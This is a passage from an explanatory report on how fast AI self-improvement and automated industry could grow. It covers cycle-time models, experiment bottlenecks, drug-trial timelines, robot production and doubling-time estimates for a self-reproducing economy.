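Cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to two years. Cycle times that shrink towards zero more slowly can fail it. For example, the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

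Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In the first of Ord's two examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process has a singularity, because only its cycle times have a finite sum. But if A starts at 1 in both, then after four cycles, or a little over two years, A has more than 600 digits in the first process. In the second, it has roughly tripled, and the singularity is still about a century away. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will grow over any period that people care about.

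### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasts of AI progress often give doubling times, which combine the length of a cycle with the size of its gain. A three-month cycle that doubles capability has a doubling time of three months. If the same cycle raised capability sixteenfold, the doubling time would be about three weeks, but researchers would still wait three months for each new system. The 12-day doubling in the example based on Chan and colleagues' estimates is also possible with three-month cycles, if each cycle raises capability roughly 200-fold.

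Doubling time can therefore shrink towards zero while generation time stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next. Checking each new system may also require more resources. Ord warns against inferring too much from rising growth rates for the same reason. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

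Li and colleagues get a similar result with a continuous equation. In their model, the research workforce depends on the AI systems that existed a fixed time earlier, because deployment takes time. Any delay, even a day, removes the singularity. With a three-month delay and the estimates from Chan and colleagues, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Once this pattern sets in, a system that had improved a hundredfold would reach ten-thousandfold after 6.4 months and a hundred-millionfold after another 6.4. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations rather than forecasts.

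Companies can overlap their training runs, but this does not remove the delay. A company that starts a three-month run every month will have a new model every month, but what it learns from using each model can only shape runs that start after that model is finished. Li and colleagues' proof does not cover the case where AI can also improve in a second way that has no delay, and their result would change in that case. No real way of improving AI is instantaneous, but some are far quicker than a training run.

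### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives an early model of shortening cycles. At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that progress would speed up in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once AI had doubled that community, costs would halve every two years, and the same money would buy still more artificial scientists. The equations reach infinity after 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on how much people spend on the machines. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and predicted at least hundredfold growth over the 11 years in the middle case.

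Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much such results depend on optimistic assumptions. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, for example because both the number of computers and the power of each increase, the model again produces a singularity.

In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, AI researchers run on computers, and each cycle of their work doubles the computers' speed, so the next cycle takes half as long. If the first cycle takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. All the cycles together take four years, at which point the computers' speed is infinite.

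Now suppose no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory takes that long to produce the new chips. The first four cycles take 3.75 years, as before, and the fifth takes three months, ending at year 4. By then speed has doubled five times, so it is 32 times its starting level. After that, it doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. The table shows speed as a multiple of its starting level, and also includes a one-year floor and a loop whose cycles never shorten.

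| End of year | No floor | Three-month floor | One-year floor | All cycles take two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 32 | 8 |

How long the minimum cycle is matters much more than whether there is a minimum. Any minimum rules out infinite growth, but computers could still become more than 8,000 times faster in six years if it were three months, compared with 32 times faster if it were one year.

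Growth also depends on the size of each gain. The example assumes a doubling per cycle, which produces steady exponential growth once cycles reach their minimum length. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the percentage gain per cycle kept rising, growth would remain faster than exponential even with cycles of constant length. Ord notes that AI progress could become dangerously fast even without any of this. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

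### How long real cycles take

Estimates of generation time run from seconds to decades. In the table, a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on today's leading chips. Forethought published its figures in March 2025 and describes them as rough.

| Improvement | Time for one cycle | Source |
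|---|---|---|
| Changing a model's tools or scaffold | Seconds to a day | Ord, Forethought |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Days to months | Forethought |
| Training a new leading model | Three months or more | Chan and colleagues |
| Designing a new chip and printing a stock of it | Many months | Forethought |
| Building a new chip factory | Years | Forethought |
| Developing a successor to EUV lithography | Decades | Ord |

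The quickest cycles are unlikely to drive an explosion alone. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold while the underlying model stays the same. It might find some improvements, but Ord expects them to run out soon because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Forethought cites estimates that certain changes made after training improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute would. But a company could repeat such gains only if each new model made new ones possible.

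The slowest cycles need not determine the overall speed either. Forethought expects companies to use short cycles first and move to longer ones as the gains run out, by which time AI may have shortened the longer ones too. The overall speed would depend on how much each kind of improvement could deliver before companies had to move to the next.

Training runs are the most important cycle in the software loop, and they have been getting longer, whereas a singularity would require them to get shorter. Epoch AI finds that the time companies spend training their leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. It expects that runs longer than about nine months will not be economically worthwhile, and estimates that companies will reach this limit around 2027. But companies have chosen to lengthen their runs so that they can put more computing into each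 model, because so far they have preferred better models to earlier ones.

Companies could instead use efficiency gains to shorten training, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing, and so in half the time. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double six times, because the company would use one doubling to halve its training time. Acceleration would therefore take only about 20% longer.

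Forethought's spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. In one version, AI takes over research suddenly, when training runs still last 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Software then reaches infinity after 16 months, compared with 5 months without retraining. If training runs initially last 30 days, retraining only about doubles the time. The two analyses differ mainly because gradual automation gives companies time to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, whereas with sudden automation the first cycles are long.

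Both analyses let training time keep falling, and the spreadsheet model retrains the AI continuously, with no minimum cycle length. Its infinity at 16 months is therefore the kind of result Ord's theorem rules out for real training runs. The estimates of delay are more useful for the months before training time reaches its minimum. Nobody knows what that minimum is. Chan and colleagues mention two ways to lower it, improving an existing model repeatedly and training more efficiently, but say it is unclear how far either could lower it.

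Hardware cycles vary as much as software ones. Chip factories can often start printing a new design from a company such as Nvidia without delay. An advance in EUV lithography takes longer, because ASML must build new machines and chipmakers must install them. Lead times also grow with scale, by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing, according to the best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. On past trends, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would postpone it to about 2035. This slowdown applies to a company's whole stock of chips, so a single training run could keep growing faster for a while if the company gave it a larger share. The estimate also reflects how people build data centres today. Robots that could build factories and more robots might shorten these cycles.

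### Ceilings on capability

A floor on generation time limits how fast capability can grow, while a ceiling limits how far. Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would meet both, and would then pass through four phases:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycles, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
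4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Several things could set the ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favored its opponent, and could not predict every chaotic system. Energy and chip technology could also impose limits. Neural networks may fall well short of what the same amount of computing could achieve. Training data may also lack information that people rarely write down, which would leave even a very intelligent system unable to learn certain skills.

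Some measures of capability can reach infinity without passing any such ceiling. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on a given kind of task. That is impressive but not impossible. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, behaves similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon on routine computer work might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or thinking of something new.

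Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions often assume it would continue until then. An AI system might become too large or complex to improve further, or its original design might allow only limited improvement. Explosions that began with different systems could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence.

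## Whether better reasoning can replace slow experiments

A training run is an experiment that takes place entirely inside a data centre, but researchers testing whether a drug slows a disease, or whether a coating lasts twenty years, have to wait for physical processes outside it. Some sceptics of a fast takeoff therefore argue that learning about the world requires interacting with it, money and serial time, meaning time in which each step has to wait for the result of the previous one. If so, a scientist who thought a thousand times faster would often make discoveries only slightly sooner. The sceptics' opponents reply that a better reasoner needs fewer experiments.

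### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the brain in a jar

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to treating intelligence as a brain in a jar that engineers could keep improving without changing its surroundings. He doubted that a human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because human brains come prepared for hands and a mouth. He also argued that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little to learn and few problems to practise on. Chollet concluded that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence.

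He also argued from history that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years. In *François Chollet*, an interview extract from AI Podcast Clips, he accepts that self-improvement is real and that people can accelerate any kind of problem-solving. But he expects progress to stay roughly linear, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

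Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is orderly, so some reasoners do better than others over a very wide range of problems.

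His example is a series of coin flips. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), an estimate that converges on the bias of any coin as flips accumulate. Suppose the record so far is heads, tails, tails, repeated four times. With four heads and eight tails, the rule gives heads a chance of 5/14, or about 36%. A person who notices the pattern learns more from the same twelve flips and is almost certain that heads comes next. This advantage depends on there being a pattern to find. With a fair coin, the person could not predict the next flip and would have to wait for it.

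Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience of its environment, but points out that gaining it may take three days rather than three decades. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are short and complete, so a computer can play as many games as needed and determine each result with certainty. Few scientific problems can be simulated so well.

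MIRI replies that people usually find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has grown exponentially instead of running out of wheat in 1200. That is evidence against linear progress, though steady exponential growth is not an explosion either. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology, and he suggests that AI research might speed up only fiftyfold. The number is a guess, but his example shows that someone can accept a severe bottleneck and still expect very fast progress.

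The two come closest to agreeing about the recent history of science. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that progress has looked linear, and blames human bureaucracies. If he is right, AI systems that coordinate better than people could make progress much faster, but better coordination would help less if slow experiments are to blame. Neither offers data that would distinguish between the two explanations.

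### Practice that a data centre cannot supply

A newer version of the sceptical argument concerns practice more than experiments. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, the essay behind the prediction about Alzheimer's disease, takes its title from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves in an isolated data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at the work that the tests represent. The argument has five steps:

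1. Doing most tasks well takes practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no data that would let a model practise.
3. Learning more from each example does not help, because in most cases the relevant examples do not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fill the gap.
5. So, for most fields other than coding, the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

Reed supports step 1 with the uneven abilities of current models and the way companies train them. Mechanize, which builds training environments, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure. If practice at one task carried over well to others, companies would need far fewer such environments. But this evidence concerns current training methods, and automated researchers would look for better ones. Reed replies that they could not tell which learning method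 was best without testing the options on a varied set of real problems. They could make some progress with existing data, for example by leaving a whole field out of a model's training and then measuring how quickly the model learns it.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on the difference between describing a task and doing it. Most writing about business, war or politics is commentary, so Reed compares training on it to teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is itself the work. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Even a thousandfold improvement in learning from examples doesn't help if there are no examples. But related knowledge can often partly make up for missing examples. An engineer can rule out a drone that is too heavy to fly without ever having seen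 it, and Reed accepts that today's AI could help people design drones better and faster.

For step 4, Reed gives two reasons. The first is that AI researchers can't tell whether a model has improved at a task if they never see real results. For example, on SWE-Bench, a test in which models repair software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The second, more speculative reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that people reveal what they want by buying, selling and voting, and that this information does not exist anywhere until they do. Hayek's argument applies better to commerce and politics than to chemistry. A molecule has no preferences to reveal, so a good enough simulation could in principle predict its behaviour before anyone made it.

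Even if every step is right, the conclusion covers where the data must come from but not how long they would take to collect. A model that worked in thousands of offices at once could gain more practice in a week than one person does in a career, if its users shared the data. Practice at physical work would come more slowly because it needs robots. Reed himself doubts that the world will look remotely normal in fifty years. The argument is strongest against a sudden, secret rise in every ability at once. It is weaker against a fast rise in public, whose pace would depend partly on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

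### Drawing more from each observation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the subject in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip becomes only two and a half times as fast. Thorstad's limit on faster algorithms follows from the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that science differs from shopping because better thinking can also shorten the part that seems fixed. A better reasoner could:

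- find the answer in observations that already exist;
- think of a faster test that is just as reliable;
- run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel;
- combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards;
- build equipment that speeds up testing, such as a bacterium that makes a whole series of drugs;
- build a device that works whichever of the ten likeliest answers is true, and skip the test.

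Their main example of the first method is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that its gravity bent their light as the theory predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse, because the theory already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. But Einstein could use the measurements of Mercury only because astronomers had already made them. Physics also suits this kind of reasoning, since a few laws cover a great many cases. How a human body responds to a new drug depends on a great many details left by evolution, which are much harder to work out from a few observations.

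Human engineers already do more thinking when tests are expensive. Software developers try things constantly and fix whatever breaks. The builders of a space probe can't do that, so they spend a long time getting the design right, and they equip the probe with general-purpose instruments they can control from Earth. An AI system could do the design work much faster, but like the builders, it would still rely on materials and components whose behaviour somebody has already tested.

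The If Anyone Builds It supplement also cites the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take fifteen years and took thirteen. The overall gain was modest, but researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, after improving their methods and equipment. People who find a bottleneck can sometimes remove most of it, though here they needed years to develop the tools. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very intelligent systems will sometimes have to wait for results. They expect this constraint to be much weaker than it first appears, but they don't estimate how much weaker.

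### From proofs to patients

How far better reasoning can replace slow experiments varies greatly by field. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), researchers in mathematics and physics can often evaluate an idea without physical experiments, while biologists need experiments that take time and money.

Mathematics needs no physical trials. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the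 Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reed's worry about false signals matters little here, because a proof checker can confirm a result that nobody yet understands. An isolated data centre could therefore keep making real progress in mathematics.

Software developers can run a program within seconds and undo a change that fails. Finding out whether people want the result takes longer, and automatic tests can miss this, as in the SWE-Bench example. Experiments in AI research also need scarce chips.

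Drug development is at the other extreme. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. Phase 3 is normally the last large test before a company applies for approval. According to the announcement, the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

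AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development. In its July announcement of the trial, Insilico Medicine reports that it finds a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. After that, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the target was chosen at the end of 2019. If approval comes in September 2030, as the company hopes, the whole process will have taken almost eleven years. Saving one to three years at the start is useful but doesn't change the overall pace very much.

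### Which waits could shrink

Nature sets only part of that delay. The timetable that Proffitt reports can be divided into four stages:

| Stage | Planned dates | Months | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | Number of hospitals and how fast they recruit |
| Following the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 | The course of the disease |
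| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 | The company |
| Official review | March to September 2030 | 6 | The regulator |

Recruitment takes more than half of the four years. *Respiratory Therapy* reports that the trial will use 47 centres in China, so each centre needs to enrol only about one patient every four months. The disease affects around 5 million people worldwide, which suggests that there are enough patients to recruit faster. With ten times as many centres recruiting at the same rate, enrolment would take less than three months and the whole process about two years. Cutting the application and review from a combined nine months to one would then reduce the total to about seventeen months.

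Most of the remaining time is the 52 weeks for which doctors must observe each patient. The trial mainly measures how much a patient's forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, declines each year. Adding patients makes the measurement more precise but doesn't make anyone's disease progress faster. Removing every other delay would therefore speed up this trial about fourfold at most.

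A shorter trial might be possible. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, Insilico Medicine found a difference after 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 in those who took a placebo. An AI system that understood the disease well might predict the one-year result from the first few weeks. But researchers would need records of patients followed for a full year to check such predictions, and they could still miss side effects that appear slowly. Engineers have the same problem when they heat a material to age it faster, because they need to know that heat causes the same damage as normal ageing.

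Running trials in parallel saves time only when they don't depend on one another's results. A hundred independent one-year trials can all finish in a year, but ten that each depend on the result of the last would still take ten years, however many scientists were available. Scientists who reasoned better could prepare for several possible results at once, so that fewer trials had to wait for others to finish. They could also avoid testing drugs that were never going to work, which would save the full length of each of those trials.

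Simulation could remove some trials altogether, but it has limits. Ramez Naam notes that simulating molecules is still hard, even though computing per dollar has grown trillions of times since chemists began doing it in the 1950s. Exact calculations become unmanageable as molecules grow. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that approximations are often enough. Finding the shortest route through 1.9 million cities looks hopeless in theory, but programmers have come within 0.05% of it. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need to see as well as humans. But while mathematicians can calculate how far a route is from the shortest, somebody usually has to test an approximate simulation of a drug against real molecules or patients.

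Automated laboratories address the shortage of laboratory work directly. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for cheaper ways to make protein outside living cells. The model planned experiments, sent them to a robotic laboratory and used the results to plan the next round. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that cost per gram fell by 40% from the previous best and that the yield rose by 27%. These gains in cost and yield don't show how long human scientists would have needed to achieve the same.

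*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measure of speed. It reviews studies of laboratories in which an algorithm chooses experiments and machines carry them out. Its acceleration factor is the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6, but some gains were much larger. In a simulated search based on real data about palladium films, 100 experiments chosen by the algorithm achieved as much as 10,000 random ones. The advantage also tended to be larger in problems with more variables, where blind search needs the most experiments.

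The factor of 6 measures the reduction in experiments, not in time. Research speeds up by a similar factor only when experiments run one after another and take up most of the schedule. The studies most often compared the algorithms with random selection, and a skilled human would usually choose better. Most of the studies also tested the algorithms on tables of results from finished experiments instead of running new ones. Still, Adesiji and colleagues found savings across many kinds of materials, with algorithms far less capable than the AI systems in this debate.

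When a test takes hours or days, as in making proteins or materials, running fewer experiments and using machines that work around the clock could greatly shorten research. These changes would help much less when researchers must wait a year to see whether a disease has slowed. Automated laboratories could also relieve a general shortage only after people built many more of them, along with the robots and instruments inside.

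## How fast robots and factories could multiply

People build today's laboratories, robots and chip factories, and the number of people grows slowly. If robots could do all of that work, including making more robots, they could use what they produce to expand production further. The result would be an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth of physical output.

A robot factory can keep doubling its output only if its suppliers grow too. Every robot needs motors, gears, batteries, sensors and chips. The companies that make these parts need machine tools, the toolmakers need steel and copper, and all of them need electricity and transport. Stocks and spare capacity may cover the first doubling or two. After that, mines, smelters, power stations and railways have to double too, and whichever grows most slowly holds back the rest unless something can replace it.

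Published estimates of how quickly robots and factories could double in number differ more than a hundredfold. Some of the shortest are for the late stages of the process. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. The choice of figure matters a great deal because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which would take only ten weeks at that rate.

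| Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 30 years | Recent average across types of robot |
| One year | 10 years | Fully automated industry with present technology |
| One week | 10 weeks | A possible late stage, with very small machines |

### Three stages

Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect an industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion. Robot technology improves more slowly than AI software. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even with a perfect design. Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

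In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and AI systems would advise each of them in real time, reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

- **Better workers, about 2 times:** within a single firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
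- **Better firms, about 3 times:** the top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- **More manual workers, about 2 times:** people whose office work AI has taken over would move to physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. A summary that Forethought posted online expects this to happen within a few years.

The tenfold figure is probably too high because it leaves out the extra tools and materials that twice as many factory workers would need. The factor of three for better firms also looks high given the data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a study by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant does. Only about a third of the variation in productivity between plants comes from things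 AI could plausibly improve, such as management. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and industry can reproduce itself without people. Factories full of different machines would make parts for other machines, so the whole network would reproduce without any single robot needing to build its own copy. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, since most equipment suits human bodies, but designers would later drop that constraint.

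The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and so can take in material faster. This stage is the most speculative of the three, and the weekly doubling times apply to it.

### Two routes to a doubling time of one year

Davidson and Hadshar assume that the second stage starts with today's machinery and cheap, abundant AI that controls robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies. They then estimate the doubling time in two ways.

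One way to estimate how quickly factories could double in number is to compare the value a factory adds each year with the value of its buildings and equipment. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, it could in principle pay for a second factory after one year. American manufacturing in 2022 added a little under half the value of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. This calculation leaves out the cost of human labour and the gain from running factories day and night, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain to be larger than the cost. They think better management by AI could then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

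The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the price of a new one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it earns the price of another in five months. But today's price covers only the wear on existing factories, and a rapidly growing population of robots would need new factories, which usually take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the human engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

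They give the second method less weight. Their conclusion is not quite consistent, because the main text puts the doubling time at around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". Ten doublings would take 20 years longer if each took three years instead of one.

Both methods use prices as a proxy for physical capacity. A robot may earn enough to buy another, but the second robot can be built only if someone can make its gears. The factory calculation also covers only manufacturing, not the mines and power stations that supply it.

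Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make as production expanded. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times output must double before costs halve. The figure is about 3 for the economy as a whole, 2 to 10 for farming and only 0.2 for computer chips. From such cases, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Starting from a one-year doubling time, a thousandfold increase would then take 2 to 7.5 years, compared with 10 at a constant growth rate. A commenter on the Forethought article suggested that costs would fall even faster if superintelligent engineers learned more from each batch.

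### What robot factories make now

Actual robot production is growing unevenly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, give these estimates:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
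| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average is about three years, but it mixes mature products with very new ones. Denain and Rivière regard the six-month figure for humanoids as an anomaly. Production started from almost nothing, and the machines can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because companies buy them for inspection and security.

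Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would be enormous, but manufacturers would first have to open factories. With ample money, that takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These numbers are modest for such a large output, so building the factories would delay production more than it would limit it.

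A few parts are a tighter constraint. The world already makes enough cameras, bearings and batteries for a hundredfold increase in robots. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a small motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a limb. A humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers, and manufacturers produce about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year. Each supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output in 2025, and only if no reducers go to other products. If humanoid production kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach that limit in two and a half years.

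The ceiling could rise quickly because reducers need only micrometre precision, compared with nanometres for chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The same output would make fewer robots if their hands became more dexterous. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

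If the jump in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten million would be more than 600 times 2025 output, or nine doublings in five years. They assume human engineers and workers are in charge, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Robots can multiply this fast because there are so few of them now, whereas steel and electricity start from a much larger base.

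### An economy that copies itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion* includes steel, electricity and everything else by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Binder combines the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out.

A made-up economy with one industry, which uses machines to build more machines, shows how the method works. For every dollar of annual output, the industry owns $2 worth of machines, uses 30 cents of that output as materials and spends 10 cents replacing worn-out machines. The other 60 cents go into additional machines. Its stock of machines therefore grows at 0.6 ÷ 2 = 30% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 2.3 years.

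With many industries, the same accounting becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists each industry's output, A gives the materials each one uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and K the equipment it needs per unit of output. The growth rate, g, is the same for every industry. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest rate such an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything. Binder calculates this rate together with the mix of industries it requires.

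If labour were free and factories ran as they do now, output would double in 1.1 years. Binder then adds complications one at a time. Each row of the table includes the complications in the rows above it, and the figures are doubling times in years.

| Added to the calculation | Factories run as now | Emergency schedules | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
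| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Goods for people to consume | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The tables use American data, but a coarser calculation for 16 industrial economies, including the United States, gives an average of 1.3 years with free labour.

The cost of robots hardly affects the result. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while machinery rises from 1.1% to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Heavy industry would therefore determine how fast the economy could grow. Of the factors in the table, consumption makes the largest difference, and it depends on what people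 choose to do with the output.

Today's economy has the wrong mix for multiplying robots and factories quickly, with many shops and offices but few factories that make machine tools. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to a more suitable mix, with living standards kept at or above their present level. He treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. If half of output goes to investment and construction takes six months, energy production in the model takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again. Annual doubling therefore describes an automated economy after years of rebuilding, and growth would be slower in the first few years.

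Part 3 of the series assumes the robot economy can choose its methods more freely. It would need no offices. It could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of that time. It could also revive older methods that use more workers and less machinery, as a 1947 steel mill did compared with a modern one, since robots would make labour cheap. These changes reduce Binder's central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months.

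Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. In Binder's simplest model, the growth rate g satisfies g = ke^(−gτ), where k is how much new capital each unit of capital produces per year and τ is the delay before new capital can be used. Doubling k doubles the growth rate if there is no delay, but with a one-year delay, raising k from 1 to 2 raises the growth rate only from 0.57 to 0.85 per year, which shortens the doubling time from about 15 months to 10. Further increases in factory productivity would raise growth less and less unless construction also became faster.

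### How soon a chip pays for itself

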